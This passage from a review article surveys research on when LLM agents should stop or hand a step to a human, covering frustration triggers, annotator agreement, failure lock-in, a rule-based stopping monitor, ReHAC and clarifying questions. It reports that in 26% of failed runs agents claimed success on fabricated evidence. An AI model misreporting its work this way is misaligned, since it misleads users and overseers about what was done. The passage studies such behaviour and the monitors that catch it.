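In a follow-up, *Bistable by Construction* (2026), Modgil turned on the fading, with a half-life of 150 seconds, and replayed 20 runs with different gaps between actions. With a gap of one second or less, the frustration trigger still fired constantly, a median of 18 times per run. With a gap of a minute or more, frustration faded faster than it built up, and the trigger almost never fired. The same detector could therefore be useless on both fast and slow agents. Modgil measured a median gap of 1.5 seconds in a small, fast agent, but long test suites or a wait for human approval can take over a minute.

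Measuring time in steps removes the dependence on speed. A simple error counter that subtracted a fixed amount at each step fired at the same points however long the gap between steps, though it still fired about 26 times per run. The better fix was to fire only when frustration rises past 0.7, and not again until it has fallen below 0.5 and risen past 0.7 again. This trigger fired at most three times per run, but it still didn't reproduce human timing. Across the new triggers, two of nine firings landed on actions that at least two annotators had marked, and both came from a trigger that would have fired almost continuously without an imposed waiting period.

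### Three annotators, one set of criteria

The detectors may have had an impossible target, because the three annotators disagreed. They marked 8, 6 and 15 of the 56 actions. No action received marks from all three, and only six received marks from two.

Modgil measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which compares the disagreement observed with the disagreement expected by chance:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

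Here $D_o$ is how often two annotators disagree about the same action, and $D_e$ is how often they would disagree if the same marks were assigned at random. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The annotators disagreed in 27.4% of comparisons, against 28.7% expected, so alpha was 0.047. Researchers usually want at least 0.667 before drawing even tentative conclusions. Raw agreement was much higher, at 73%, but most of it came from actions that no annotator thought worth interrupting.

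Modgil measured agreement between pairs of annotators with Cohen's kappa, which is also 0 at chance and 1 for perfect agreement. The best pair reached 0.349, and the worst scored −0.181 because its two annotators marked none of the same actions. The annotators also disagreed about what kind of help to give. Alpha was 0.226 for "reflect" and −0.106 for "clarify", and one annotator never chose "pause".

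These figures also help in judging the detectors' scores. Treating one annotator's marks as predictions of another's, ignoring the type of help, gives F1 scores of 0.43, 0.26 and 0 for the three pairs. A policy trained on one person's marks could reproduce them perfectly and still match another person's only slightly more often than chance.

One run and three annotators are too few to show how much developers disagree in general. The instructions were also evidently hard to follow, since one annotator first marked 53 of the 56 actions and had to start again after a reminder that interventions should be rare. Agreement may also be especially hard to reach on a successful run, because it contains no fatal mistake for everyone to mark.

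People can agree much better on the narrower question of where a run went wrong. In *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026), two annotators labeled each of 1,184 failed runs, marking, among other things, the step at which the decisive error occurred. Kappa was between 0.78 and 0.94 for the main labels. The annotators knew that each run had failed and could read it to the end. They also reviewed the same draft labels from a language model, which probably raised their agreement. Even so, "where did this run go wrong?" has a more definite answer than "would you step in now?", which depends on how much the person minds interrupting. The first question is probably better for training labels.

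### People wait longer than models

Language models used as judges may also time their interventions differently from people. Teo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistants Overassist*, asked people and language models to watch a small language model solve puzzles and decide whether to step in with advice. The helper saw the solver's reasoning 50 characters at a time and could intervene once. On 30 brain teasers, people stepped in on 74% of attempts, on average 74% of the way through the reasoning. Models stepped in on 94% of attempts, on average 24% of the way through.

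Many of the early interventions were unnecessary. On the six brain teasers that the solver would have got right alone, the models intervened 72% of the time, compared with 37% for people. When the models could read the complete reasoning and were told whether the answer was correct, their rate on these six fell to zero, while people's stayed about the same (40%). Some people intervened to praise the solver or point out a flawed step on the way to a correct answer.

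It's not clear how much of this applies to coding. Teo and colleagues chose brain teasers because they require little expertise, and only 25 people took part in the version where the helper had to decide as the reasoning unfolded. The task was framed as teaching, which gives people a reason to let the solver struggle. The models also intervened early and often on code debugging, but no people attempted that part. In Modgil's experiment, by contrast, gpt-5.4-mini never fired. How often a prompted judge interrupts seems to depend heavily on the model and the set-up, so its firing rate needs to be measured before anyone relies on it.

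### Why failure becomes visible late

Waiting makes sense only if the mistake can still be repaired later. *Failure as a Process* examined failed runs from seven models in three harnesses on 89 Terminal-Bench tasks. Annotators labelled three points in each run: the decisive error, the *lock-in* after which the agent made no successful correction, and the first visible sign of failure. The medians were around steps 7, 12 and 16, respectively.

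The median gap between error and lock-in was one step, although the median step for lock-in came five steps after the median step for error. In 39% of runs the error locked in immediately, while 239 runs remained recoverable for more than ten steps. A person who responds within a few steps would therefore be in time for some failures but not most.

In one run, an early error stayed hidden until the work was finished. At step 2, the agent tried to move into a project's folder, but the command failed without printing anything. The agent assumed it had worked, and by step 6 had committed to building a website in the wrong place. The next 16 steps produced no errors. At step 23, the agent tried to save the finished site to version control and got a message that the folder wasn't a repository. A trigger that counts errors or loops would have had nothing to count before then. A check before each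 action, like HiSentinel's, would examine the command before it ran, but would still need to recognize that the command might fail silently.

A person might still save a run after lock-in, because Zhao and colleagues define lock-in by what the agent went on to do. At step 23, for example, a developer might have moved the website into the right folder. But a late handoff leaves the person with more work to understand and perhaps undo.

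Visible errors also don't reliably predict which runs will fail. Signs of an error appeared in 74% of successful runs and 72% of failed ones, and 71% of successful runs recovered from at least one error. But before any lock-in, the agent acted on at least one error signal in 92% of successful runs and only 37% of failed ones. A trigger would therefore work better if it detected errors the agent ignores instead of counting errors.

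The length of a repair attempt is another possible signal. Successful recoveries took a median of five steps and failed ones twelve. A rule that called for help after five steps of repair would interrupt about half of the recoveries that were going to succeed, while one that waited for twelve would let about half of the failed ones finish before it called for help. In 26% of failed runs, the agent concealed the failure by claiming success based on fabricated evidence, usually from lock-in onwards.

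A language model reading the run did little better than these simple signals. Zhao and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the opening portions of 600 runs and asked whether each had already locked in. Its alarms were right 82% of the time, but it caught only 18% of locked-in runs when it knew just the task's name. Giving it the task's main requirements as well raised the share caught to 29%. The requirements helped most with errors that are invisible without them, raising the share of ignored requirements it caught from 3% to 22%. Even so, its median warning time was zero steps before lock-in.

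### Learn then Bet: rules chosen by data

The detectors so far rely either on someone's guess about which symptoms matter or on a model's judgement. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn then Bet*, let data choose the symptoms but keep the result readable. Their monitor stops runs that are likely to fail. It doesn't consult a human, although a developer could connect the same alarm to a handoff. It works in four stages:

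1. A language model proposes yes-or-no conditions, such as "at least two tool errors in the first 20 steps". Varying the numbers and time windows, and adding the opposite of each condition, gives a pool of 5,356.
2. A search program combines the conditions into rules. A rule fires when all of its conditions hold, and the monitor fires when any rule does. The program repeatedly adds or removes a condition or a rule and tests the result on past runs.
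3. During a new run, the monitor updates a score after every step, depending on whether it fired.
4. From step 50 on, the agent stops if the score reaches 100.

The search looks for rules that fire on most steps of failing runs and on fewer steps of successful ones. From step 50 on, it tracks the share of steps so far on which the monitor has fired, and takes the highest value for each successful run and the lowest for each failed run. It then tries to maximize the gap between the two groups, but may ignore 10% of the successes and 60% of the failures, so the monitor was never expected to catch most failures. For the chosen rules, the dividing values were 0.68 for successes and 0.88 for failures, and Chen and colleagues set the reference rate $p$ halfway between, at 0.78.

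The score works like a gambler's money. The gambler starts with 1 and bets at every step that the monitor will fire. If $X_t$ is 1 when it fires and 0 when it doesn't, the score changes as follows:

$$E_t = E_{t-1} \times \frac{e^{bX_t}}{1 - p + p\,e^{b}}$$

The stake $b$ sets how much the gambler can win or lose on each step. With $p = 0.78$ and $b \approx 0.328$, a step on which the monitor fires multiplies the score by 1.065, and a silent step multiplies it by 0.768. The first five steps of a run might look like this:

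| Step | Does the monitor fire? | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Start | | 1.00 |
| 1 | Yes | 1.07 |
| 2 | Yes | 1.14 |
| 3 | Yes | 1.21 |
| 4 | No | 0.93 |
| 5 | Yes | 0.99 |

If the monitor fires on 78% of steps, the bet is fair, and a gambler making fair bets has at most a 1% chance of ever turning 1 into 100. A score of 100 is therefore good evidence that the monitor is firing more often than the 78% reference rate. Unlike Modgil's original frustration score, this one can fall, and one step on which the monitor doesn't fire cancels about four on which it does.

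The monitor is also slow. Even if it fires on every step, the score passes 100 only at step 73, so it cannot stop a run between steps 50 and 72, although it officially starts at step 50. For the score to reach 100 at step 100, the monitor can have failed to fire on at most five steps. One failed run in the paper spent most of its time rewriting the same test script and ended at step 72 with a score of 9.7, too early for the monitor to have stopped it whatever the agent did.

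### The guarantee and its assumptions

Chen and colleagues prove upper limits on the probability that the monitor stops a run that would have succeeded and on the probability that it misses one that would have failed. These limits hold with a chosen level of confidence for the rules actually learned, and the same runs can be used to learn the rules and set the threshold. The researchers checked the proofs by computer in the language Lean.

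The proof needs two main assumptions. The first is that new successful runs are statistically interchangeable with the old successful ones, and new failures with old failures. The second is that replacing some training runs with similar ones seldom changes the monitor's behaviour much, although it may change the wording of the rules. The first assumption would fail if a developer switched to another model, updated the harness or gave the agent a new kind of task. The guarantee would then not apply until the developer collected new runs.

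The guarantee is also weak for small samples. The training data included only 34 successful runs, so even with perfectly stable rules, the formula can't bound the false alarm rate below about 27% at 95% confidence. The measured rate is therefore more informative here than the guaranteed one.

### Results on 120 runs

The experiment used Ministral 3 8B, a small model, on the 300 tasks of SWE-bench Lite. Chen and colleagues learned the rules from 180 runs and tested them on the other 120, of which 22 would have succeeded and 98 failed:

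| | Stopped | Allowed to finish |
|---|---|---|
| Would have failed | 29 | 69 |
| Would have succeeded | 3 | 19 |

The monitor stopped 30% of the failing runs and 14% of the runs that would have succeeded, and saved 34% of the tokens. The success rate among finished runs rose from 18.3% to 21.6%, but the number of solved tasks fell from 22 to 19. Because the test had only 22 successes, the actual false alarm rate could plausibly be from about 3% to 35%.

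About 91% of the runs the monitor stopped would have failed, compared with 82% of all runs. Stopping 32 runs at random would have included about 26 failures and six successes, and would have done at least as well as the monitor about one time in ten. Chen and colleagues compare the monitor only with letting every run finish. Since the monitor can't act before step 73, the obvious alternative is a fixed limit of about 73 steps, which would need no training. Without that comparison, the experiment doesn't show that learning the rules was worthwhile.

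A stronger agent would also change the balance. If an agent solved 80 of 100 tasks and the monitor stopped the same shares of failing and successful runs as before, it would stop about six failures and eleven successes, so nearly two thirds of the stops would be false alarms.

The seven rules have ten conditions in total, so they are short enough to inspect. Some describe obvious trouble, such as eight repeated failed actions in the last 50 steps. Another fires when the agent had made fewer than three edits as of eight steps earlier, which is true at the start of every run. The sixth fires when the agent has repeated fewer than two actions in its first 50 steps and has fewer than 32 repeated failures overall. That describes many healthy runs, and the rule may reflect a coincidence in the training data.

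This rule contributed to one of the three false alarms. The agent changed Django's default permissions for uploaded files at step 19, and a test at step 28 showed the new permissions working. The sixth rule kept firing, as did a seventh that depended partly on two tool errors in the first 20 steps, which no later progress could erase. At step 73, the score reached 102.57 and the monitor stopped the run. The score reached the same value at the same step in a failed run where the agent kept trying to replace text that wasn't in the file. A developer who read the rules could delete the sixth and test the monitor again, which would be much harder with a neural network.

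Using this alarm to call a person would require different evidence, because the labels record only whether the agent failed alone, and an interruption can make a run worse. An alarm at step 73 may also come long after the decisive error. The delay matters less when the aim is to save tokens, since even a late stop saves the tokens the rest of the run would have used.

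## ReHAC: reinforcement learning of which steps a human should take

Feng and colleagues collected the evidence about human help that the monitor just described lacks, by having people and an agent share the steps of the same tasks in many combinations. They then trained a policy on the results. Their method, ReHAC (Reinforcement Learning-based Human-Agent Collaboration), is the first full statement of the learned approach for LLM agents. It dates from 2024 and used GPT-3.5 as the agent, Llama 2 as the policy and often GPT-4 in place of the human. Current agents would score far higher, but its way of weighing a handoff doesn't depend on the model.

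### Who takes the step

ReHAC trains a policy to decide whether the agent or the human takes each step, and leaves the agent itself unchanged. The policy reads the task and the trajectory so far, then assigns the next step. Whoever gets the step chooses the action, such as a search or a database query, and the policy decides again once the result is in. Each handoff therefore covers only one step, and the agent may get the next one.

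For a state $s$ (the task and trajectory so far) and a choice $a$ (agent or human), the reward is

$$R(s,a) = T(s,a) - \lambda\, C(s,a)$$

Here $T$ is the expected final score after that choice, $C$ is the number of steps the human takes afterwards, and $\lambda$ is the penalty for each of those steps. On a 0 to 100 scale, $\lambda = 0.08$ takes 8 points off the score for every handoff. The researchers estimate the reward from stored runs that reached the same state and made the same choice.

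The *advantage* of a choice is its reward minus the average reward of the two choices:

$$A(s,a) = R(s,a) - \tfrac{1}{2}\big[R(s,\text{agent}) + R(s,\text{human})\big]$$

In an invented example, runs in which the human took the next step averaged a score of 60 with two handoffs, while runs in which the agent took it averaged 45 with one handoff. At $\lambda = 0.08$, the rewards are 60 − 16 = 44 for the human and 45 − 8 = 37 for the agent. The human's advantage is 3.5 and the agent's is −3.5, so training makes a handoff here more probable. At $\lambda = 0.2$, the agent would get the step, because the extra handoff would add only 15 points to the score and 20 to the penalty. This is the general decision rule from the start, with averages over stored runs in place of the true values.

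### Training on stored runs

Training moves the policy's parameters $\theta$ in the direction

$$\sum_{s,a} w(s,a)\, A(s,a)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s) \;+\; \alpha\, \nabla_\theta H(\pi_\theta)$$

$\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the policy makes choice $a$ in state $s$, and the gradient $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ is the direction of parameter change that raises this probability fastest. Multiplying the gradient by the advantage makes good choices more probable and bad ones less so. Choices that affect the outcome more also change the parameters more.

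The weight $w$ is the capped correction for offline training mentioned earlier. It is the new policy's probability for the choice divided by the old policy's, kept between 0.7 and 1.3. The old policy assigned each step to the human or the agent with equal probability, so if the new policy gives a choice a probability of 0.6, the weight is 0.6/0.5 = 1.2. At 0.9 the ratio would be 1.8, which the cap reduces to 1.3.

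$H$ is the *entropy* of the policy's choice, which is highest when the options are equally likely and zero when one option has all the probability. Adding it discourages the policy from settling on one option after only a few runs. The factor $\alpha$ sets the weight of this term. ReHAC sets it to zero in five of its ten training configurations, so the term is optional.

The weight corrects only for the current decision. Later steps in the stored runs still went to the human about half the time, regardless of what the new policy would have done. This can distort the estimates when the trained policy rarely calls the human, because a human often had a chance to repair an agent's mistake later in the stored runs but may not get one when the policy is deployed. The training data may then make an early handoff look less valuable than it would be.

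### The runs and the policy model

The main dataset, HotpotQA, consists of questions that require combining facts from several Wikipedia articles. At each step, the agent or a human could search for an article, look up a keyword in it, or finish with an answer, and each run had at most seven steps. Feng and colleagues hired 14 graduate students at about $10 an hour, who produced 1,937 runs on 141 questions over four days. The researchers tried to cover both the agent and a human taking each step.

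That is about 14 runs per question, while seven steps allow 128 ways to divide them between the human and the agent, so many of the estimates must come from only one or two runs. The students could also consult GPT-4's answers, so some of the help recorded as human came from GPT-4.

The policy was the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. The researchers trained it with LoRA, which adds a small set of new parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. The 13-billion-parameter version earned slightly more reward on HotpotQA and slightly less on the SQL tasks described below, so model size made little difference.

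### Results with people

In the first test, people worked with the agent on 100 new HotpotQA questions. The researchers trained two policies for each value of $\lambda$, one on the runs with people and one on similar runs in which GPT-4 took the human's steps. The table shows the intervention rate, the share of steps that went to a person.

| λ | ReHAC, trained with people | ReHAC, trained with GPT-4 | Prompted policy |
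|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 78% | 79% | 47% |
| 0.08 | 45% | 53% | 47% |
| 0.10 | 25% | 27% | 47% |

ReHAC earned more reward than the prompted policy or a random assignment of steps. It called people more often than the prompted policy at $\lambda = 0.06$ and less often at 0.10, so part of its lead comes from adjusting the number of handoffs to the penalty for each one. The prompted policy couldn't do this because its instructions didn't include $\lambda$, only a warning that human intervention would "significantly increase the cost". Stating the penalty in the prompt might have closed some of the gap, but the researchers didn't test this.

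The handoff rate is sensitive to $\lambda$ between 6 and 10 points because that range includes the value of a typical handoff. In the simulated version of the experiment, giving every step to the helper added 8.4 points per handoff. A small change in $\lambda$ therefore changes the decision on many steps. Anyone who guesses $\lambda$ could get three times as many interruptions as they wanted, and changing it requires training a new policy.

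At $\lambda = 0.06$ and 0.08, the policy trained with GPT-4 as a simulated human worked better with real people than the policy trained with people. Feng and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's steps were more consistent and so easier to learn from. The students' access to GPT-4's answers may also have made their help more like GPT-4's. It is encouraging that a policy trained with a simulated human can work with real ones, since runs with people are by far the most expensive part of the method.

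### Results with GPT-4 as the human

The researchers then used GPT-4 as the simulated human in testing as well, which let them add two more datasets. The figures below are for $\lambda = 0.08$ and 100 test tasks. The paper lists $T$ and $R$ but not the number of handoffs per task, $C$, which follows from the reward formula as $C = (T - R)/\lambda$. For ReHAC on HotpotQA, it is (46.90 − 31.38)/8 = 1.94.

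| Policy on HotpotQA | Intervention rate | Score (T) | Reward (R) | Handoffs per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent only | 0% | 22.4 | 22.4 | 0 |
| Imitation learning | 22% | 31.5 | 24.7 | 0.85 |
| Prompted | 34% | 40.5 | 29.3 | 1.40 |
| Random | 51% | 42.7 | 27.3 | 1.92 |
| ReHAC | 51% | 46.9 | 31.4 | 1.94 |
| GPT-4 only | 100% | 54.8 | 23.9 | 3.87 |

The score is F1, computed on the words shared between the given answer and the correct one. The most informative comparison is with the random policy, which made almost exactly as many handoffs as ReHAC but scored 4.2 points lower. That gap is the benefit of choosing the right steps. On 100 questions it could be chance, although ReHAC also earned the most reward on the other two datasets.

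The paper reports an average relative improvement of 25.8% over the baselines on HotpotQA, but that average includes the weakest baselines, such as never calling the helper and always calling it. The table shows a 7% improvement over the prompted policy, which is the best baseline.

InterCode-SQL is the only coding task in the study. The agent receives a request in English, writes a SQL query, sees the result, and can revise the query over up to eight steps. The score measures how much the returned results overlap with the correct ones.

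| Policy on InterCode-SQL | Intervention rate | Score (T) | Reward (R) | Handoffs per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent only | 0% | 53.0 | 53.0 | 0 |
| Imitation learning | 1% | 54.0 | 53.5 | 0.06 |
| Prompted | 10% | 59.3 | 54.7 | 0.58 |
| Random | 50% | 66.0 | 44.2 | 2.72 |
| ReHAC | 4% | 62.0 | 60.1 | 0.24 |
| GPT-4 only | 100% | 73.0 | 33.7 | 4.91 |

ReHAC made 24 handoffs over 100 tasks and scored 9 points more than the agent alone. Handing every step to GPT-4 took 491 handoffs and added 20 points. ReHAC therefore got nearly half of that gain with 5% of the handoffs, which is the paper's best evidence that a trained policy can find the few steps where help matters. Its lead over the prompted policy is less certain, because about half of it comes from making fewer handoffs (24 instead of 58) and the other half from a score difference equivalent to fewer than three tasks in 100.

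The run ends as soon as the query gets full marks, so the harness must already have the correct answer, and the set-up uses the score to guide further attempts. The agent can use this feedback to repair many of its own mistakes, which may be one reason so few handoffs were worthwhile. Ordinary software work may not provide such feedback. A coding agent on SWE-bench never sees the hidden tests, and a developer's own project may have no test for what the developer wants.

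GPT-4 also had no more information about the task than the agent did, although it was a more capable model. These experiments therefore measure the value of passing a hard step to someone more skilled, not the value of asking a user for a fact or preference that only the user knows.

On StrategyQA, which asks yes-or-no questions that require several unstated reasoning steps, ReHAC helped only slightly. It raised the score from 60 to 66 with 0.61 handoffs per question, but the penalty for handoffs offset most of that gain. Its reward was 61.1, compared with 60.0 for never calling GPT-4 and 59.1 for the prompted policy.

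### The missing fixed trigger

The first version of the paper concluded that ReHAC performs better and is "more generalizable than heuristic rule-based or prompt-based approaches". The published version dropped the claim about generalizing but still describes the method as better than traditional heuristics. Neither version tests a rule that responds to the trajectory. The baselines are random choice, prompting, imitation learning, agent only and human only.

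The paper's examples suggest an obvious rule to try, which is to hand the next step to a person when the agent's last step fails. In one example, the agent has to find out when Singapore Airlines began using the central figure in its branding. Working alone, it searches repeatedly without success and gives up. With ReHAC, the agent's first search finds nothing, and a person takes the next step, searching for the airline itself. The agent then looks up a phrase in the article without success, and the person takes over again, searches for "Singapore Girl" and finds the answer, 1972.

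A rule that hands over the step after every failed search or lookup would have called the person at both of those points. Across this example and two others, the rule would have made four of ReHAC's six handoffs and no extra ones. One of the two it would have missed was the final step of the Singapore Airlines question, where the person only had to state a year already on the page. The researchers picked these examples as illustrations, so the examples don't establish how often the rule and the policy would agree over a whole test set. But the rule needs one line of code and no training, and without testing it, nobody can tell how much of ReHAC's benefit came from reacting to failed searches.

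The random baseline has a similar weakness, because the researchers fixed its rate at 50% instead of tuning it. This hardly matters on HotpotQA, where a smooth curve through the scores for agent only, random and GPT-4 only puts the best random rate close to 50%. On the other two datasets, a random handoff adds fewer than 5 points and incurs a penalty of 8, so the best random policy would make almost no handoffs and earn about as much as the agent alone. ReHAC's lead over a tuned random policy would then be about 4 points on HotpotQA, 1 on StrategyQA and 7 on InterCode.

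In other settings, choosing at random at a tuned rate has been hard to beat. In *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025) compared 23 methods in 19 game and simulated robot environments. An agent that had mastered its training tasks moved to harder ones, where it could give control to an expert at any step. In several environments, calling the expert at random, at a rate tuned in advance, beat more elaborate methods, including some that call the expert when the agent's confidence is low. No method came first in more than three environments.

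Those methods had no access to the expert during training. When Danesh and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a policy with the expert in the test environments, it did substantially better than the other methods in 10 of the 19 environments. ReHAC's experiments are closer to this favourable case, because training and testing used questions from the same dataset and the same kind of helper. A trained policy may beat simple rules under those conditions but lose that advantage when the tasks change.

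### Imitation learning against reinforcement learning

Feng and colleagues also trained a policy by *imitation learning*, here supervised fine-tuning on examples of good decisions. For each state, they kept the half of the choices with the highest rewards. Since there were two choices, this meant labelling each state "agent" or "human", whichever earned the higher reward. The resulting policy called GPT-4 too rarely on every dataset. It did so on 22% of steps in HotpotQA, 5% in StrategyQA and 1% in InterCode, compared with 51%, 20% and 4% for ReHAC.

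One likely reason is that a label records which choice was better but not by how much. Suppose a policy can't distinguish between ten states. In seven of them the agent would have managed alone, so a handoff loses 8 points, while in the other three a handoff gains a net 40 points. Most of the labels are "agent", so a policy trained to imitate them keeps all ten steps with the agent. Reinforcement learning weights each state by its advantage. Handing over all ten would gain 3 × 40 − 7 × 8 = 64 points, so it learns to hand them over. Often, missed handoffs are rare but lose many points, while unnecessary handoffs are common but lose few. A policy trained on plain labels then tends to hand over too few steps.

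The imitation-learning policy also did well on its training questions but poorly on new ones, while ReHAC's reward rose on both. Some memorisation is unsurprising with only 141 HotpotQA training questions.

Reinforcement learning also did better in a test with household robots. In *Grounding Multimodal LLMs to Embodied Agents that Ask for Help*, Ramrakhya, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated robot to fetch an object after a vague request such as "bring the cup". The robot could ask yes-or-no questions, which a language model answered. Reinforcement learning beat all the alternatives, including supervised fine-tuning on synthetic examples, by 40.3 percentage points in new rooms and by 19.1 points on new tasks that required more questions than any in training.

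However, the reward had to be detailed. A language model given the correct object scored each action and question. When Ramrakhya and colleagues rewarded progress on the physical task but not asking the right question, the robot did little better than chance. A score for the final result was enough to train ReHAC, but its policy only had to choose between two options in runs of at most eight steps, and many coding runs are far longer.

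### How far the policy carries over

The published version of the paper contains three tests of generalization. In the first, the researchers took a policy trained on HotpotQA and used it, without further training, under Reflexion, a framework in which the agent attempts a question several times and writes notes on its failures in between. The policy earned more reward than the agent alone or the human alone in every attempt. The questions and the type of agent stayed the same, so this shows that the policy still works when the harness changes. The researchers didn't compare it with the prompted or random policy here, and the agent alone and the human alone are easy to beat on HotpotQA, where even random assignment beats both.

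In the second test, the human edited the agent's actions instead of taking over steps. The agent proposed an action first, and the policy, which now also read that proposal, decided whether a human should edit it. This setup is closer to a permission prompt. The policy again earned more reward than the baselines. This suggests the training method suits more than one kind of handoff, but it doesn't show that a policy trained for takeovers could decide when to request edits.

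In the third test, a single policy learned from HotpotQA and StrategyQA together. Compared with policies trained on each dataset alone, it earned a slightly lower reward on HotpotQA (30.8 instead of 31.4) and a slightly higher one on StrategyQA (61.6 instead of 61.1). On HotpotQA it also handed off fewer steps (33% instead of 51%) and scored lower (41.1 instead of 46.9). Two policies can therefore earn nearly equal rewards even though one interrupts about 1.5 times as often as the other. If users find interruptions more annoying than $\lambda$ reflects, the reward alone would be a poor basis for choosing which policy to install.

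None of these tests uses a kind of task that was absent from training. The paper doesn't include the obvious experiment of training on the question-answering sets and testing on InterCode, or the reverse. HiL-Bench, discussed below, tests transfer between SQL and software tasks, but for asking questions rather than for takeovers.

### When the human is no better than the agent

Feng and colleagues list as a limitation their assumption that people perform better than agents. In their experiments, GPT-4 scored 54.8 on HotpotQA when it took every step, while the GPT-3.5 agent scored 22.4. With a gap this wide, handing off almost any difficult step is likely to help, and the policy only has to decide whether it helps enough to justify the handoff.

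The reward formula doesn't require the human to be better than the agent. If people did worse on some steps, runs where they took those steps would score lower, and training would assign the steps to the agent. The assumption that the human is better comes from the data, which record how much a particular helper added to a particular agent. If a developer replaced the GPT-3.5 agent with one that scored 72 on InterCode, almost as much as the helper's 73, the old policy might still hand over the steps that GPT-3.5 used to get wrong, although most of them would no longer be worth 8 points. The policy would need new training runs, and those would become less useful each time the model changed again.

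A later method shows how the helper's ability and the agent's own progress affect the benefit of asking for help. *Adaptive Collaboration with Humans* (Yang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes HILA, in which several agents work on the same problem and each can endorse another's answer, write a new one or defer to an expert. Its reward closely resembles ReHAC's. It is correctness minus a penalty for the choice, compared with the average over the available choices. The expert was again a language model, usually GPT-4o-mini. Stronger experts led to better results on all three sets of problems tested.

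Training HILA only to choose when to defer had a modest effect. The table compares this effect with that of additional training on the expert's answers, using school mathematics problems (GSM8K), competition mathematics (AMC) and a general knowledge test (MMLU).

| HILA | GSM8K: accuracy (deferrals) | AMC: accuracy (deferrals) | MMLU: accuracy (deferrals) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 88.2% (29%) | 33.3% (24%) | 68.3% (19%) |
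| Trained when to defer | 88.4% (26%) | 32.5% (20%) | 70.5% (15%) |
| Also trained on the expert's answers | 89.9% (17%) | 35.8% (12%) | 73.6% (5%) |

Better timing reduced deferrals by three or four per hundred decisions at about the same accuracy. Learning from the expert's answers reduced them considerably more and raised accuracy. A team that already records what its developers do when they take over a step may therefore gain more from using those records to improve the agent than from using them to refine the handoff policy. HILA scored 72.2% on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, compared with 62.2% for the best system without an expert. Yang and colleagues don't separate the effect of timing from the effect of GPT-4o-mini's help in that comparison.

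When the machine is clearly stronger than the human, a policy can instead decide which of the human's steps the machine should take. *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* (2026) studies this in chess, where an AI may override a limited share of a player's moves. The policy again has to find the moves where an override most improves the rest of the game.

### A budget in place of λ

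More managers could set a budget, such as one question per task, than could say how many points of quality a question is worth. Min, Wu and colleagues (2025) start from such a budget in *Self-Regulation and Requesting Interventions*. They run an agent on 1,000 training tasks, giving it help at random, and record how often each state leads to each other state with and without help. They score the states with a *process reward model*, a language model trained to estimate the chance of success from a given state.

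*Tabular reinforcement learning* then computes the best decision for every recorded state, given a penalty for each help request. If the policy would request too much help, the program raises the penalty and recalculates. This takes minutes and needs no new runs. Finally, a language model learns to imitate the decisions in the table.

The tasks are household errands in a text simulation, such as finding a toy from an ambiguous hint. No person is involved: the help comes from a stronger model or from a search over several candidate actions. With the stronger model as helper, the results on the harder type of errand were:

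| Policy | Requests per task | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 0 | 30% |
| Help when estimated success is low | 1.0 | 42.5% |
| Help at random | 1.1 | 47.5% |
| Trained policy | 1.0 | 62.5% |
| Help at every step | 7.8 | 67.5% |

The simple threshold did worse than asking for help at random times because one helped step raised the estimate, so the agent resumed and soon got stuck again. The table covers only 40 test tasks, so the trained policy's lead over random help amounts to six tasks. The budget is also only an average, and with a lower penalty per request, the policy made 2.2 requests per task instead of the predicted 1.1.

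Imitation worked here partly because the labels covered many situations. When Min and colleagues trained only on states along the best route, success on training tasks with gaps in the table fell from 49% to 29%, and requests rose from 0.8 to 3.4 per task. Covering so many situations took about 21,000 runs, roughly ten times as many as ReHAC's students produced. That is feasible when the helper is a program, but hardly when it is a developer.

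## Clarifying questions: a trained method and two untrained ones

In ReHAC's experiments, the helper was more capable than the agent but had no more information about the task. When a coding agent asks its user a question, the user is often the weaker programmer but knows a fact the agent needs. The policy then has to decide what to ask as well as when, because a question the user can't answer wastes time.

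An issue from SWE-bench Verified illustrates the choice. A user of Sphinx, a program that builds documentation from text files, reports unexpected spaces in the PDF output where Sphinx highlights Python code. *Asking What Matters* (Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig, 2026) uses a version of the issue that omits what the faulty output looks like, how to reproduce it and which software versions the user had.

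An agent that makes an assumption instead of asking would build a small document, look for stray spaces and remove the code that inserts them. That may work, but the agent could remove spaces the user didn't mean, and its own test wouldn't reveal the mistake.

GPT-5 wrote four questions about this issue. Three were about versions and configuration. In the other, it asked for a minimal project with the intermediate LaTeX file, and whether the spaces were explicit or came from the typesetting program, which few users would know. A much smaller model, trained to ask questions, asked for screenshots of correct and incorrect output, an example that reproduces the problem, and the software versions. The original issue contains the answers to all three requests.

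### Ask or Assume: a second agent that looks for gaps

In *Ask or Assume?*, Edwards and Schuster (2026) tested whether an agent can notice such gaps without training. They used a variant of SWE-bench Verified's 500 tasks with details missing from the issues. HiSentinel's monitor was later tested on the same variant. *Interactive Agents to Overcome Ambiguity in Software Engineering* (2025), an earlier benchmark, made such a variant by having GPT-4o summarise each issue, keeping its technical terms but cutting the detail.

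The method divides the work between two agents. The main agent explores the repository and edits the code. The *intent agent* reads the run history and judges whether the task lacks information that the user should supply, but writes no code. This is a prompted policy, since neither agent is trained to make this decision.

The table gives resolved rates from *When Coding Agents Should Ask Instead of Guess* (2026), an article on the paper's June revision.

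| Set-up | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Kimi K2.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Details missing, no questions allowed | 54.8% | – |
| Details missing, one agent codes and asks | 61.2% | 61.6% |
| Details missing, separate intent agent | 69.4% | 69.4% |
| Full issue | 70.4% | 72.8% |

With Claude, the single agent recovered 41% of the loss from the missing details, and the pair recovered 94%. The separation may explain the difference, but the intent agent also adds a second reading of the run, which could help in other ways. The pair also asked its questions earlier, with 42% early in the run and 43% in the middle, while the single agent asked 44% of its questions late.

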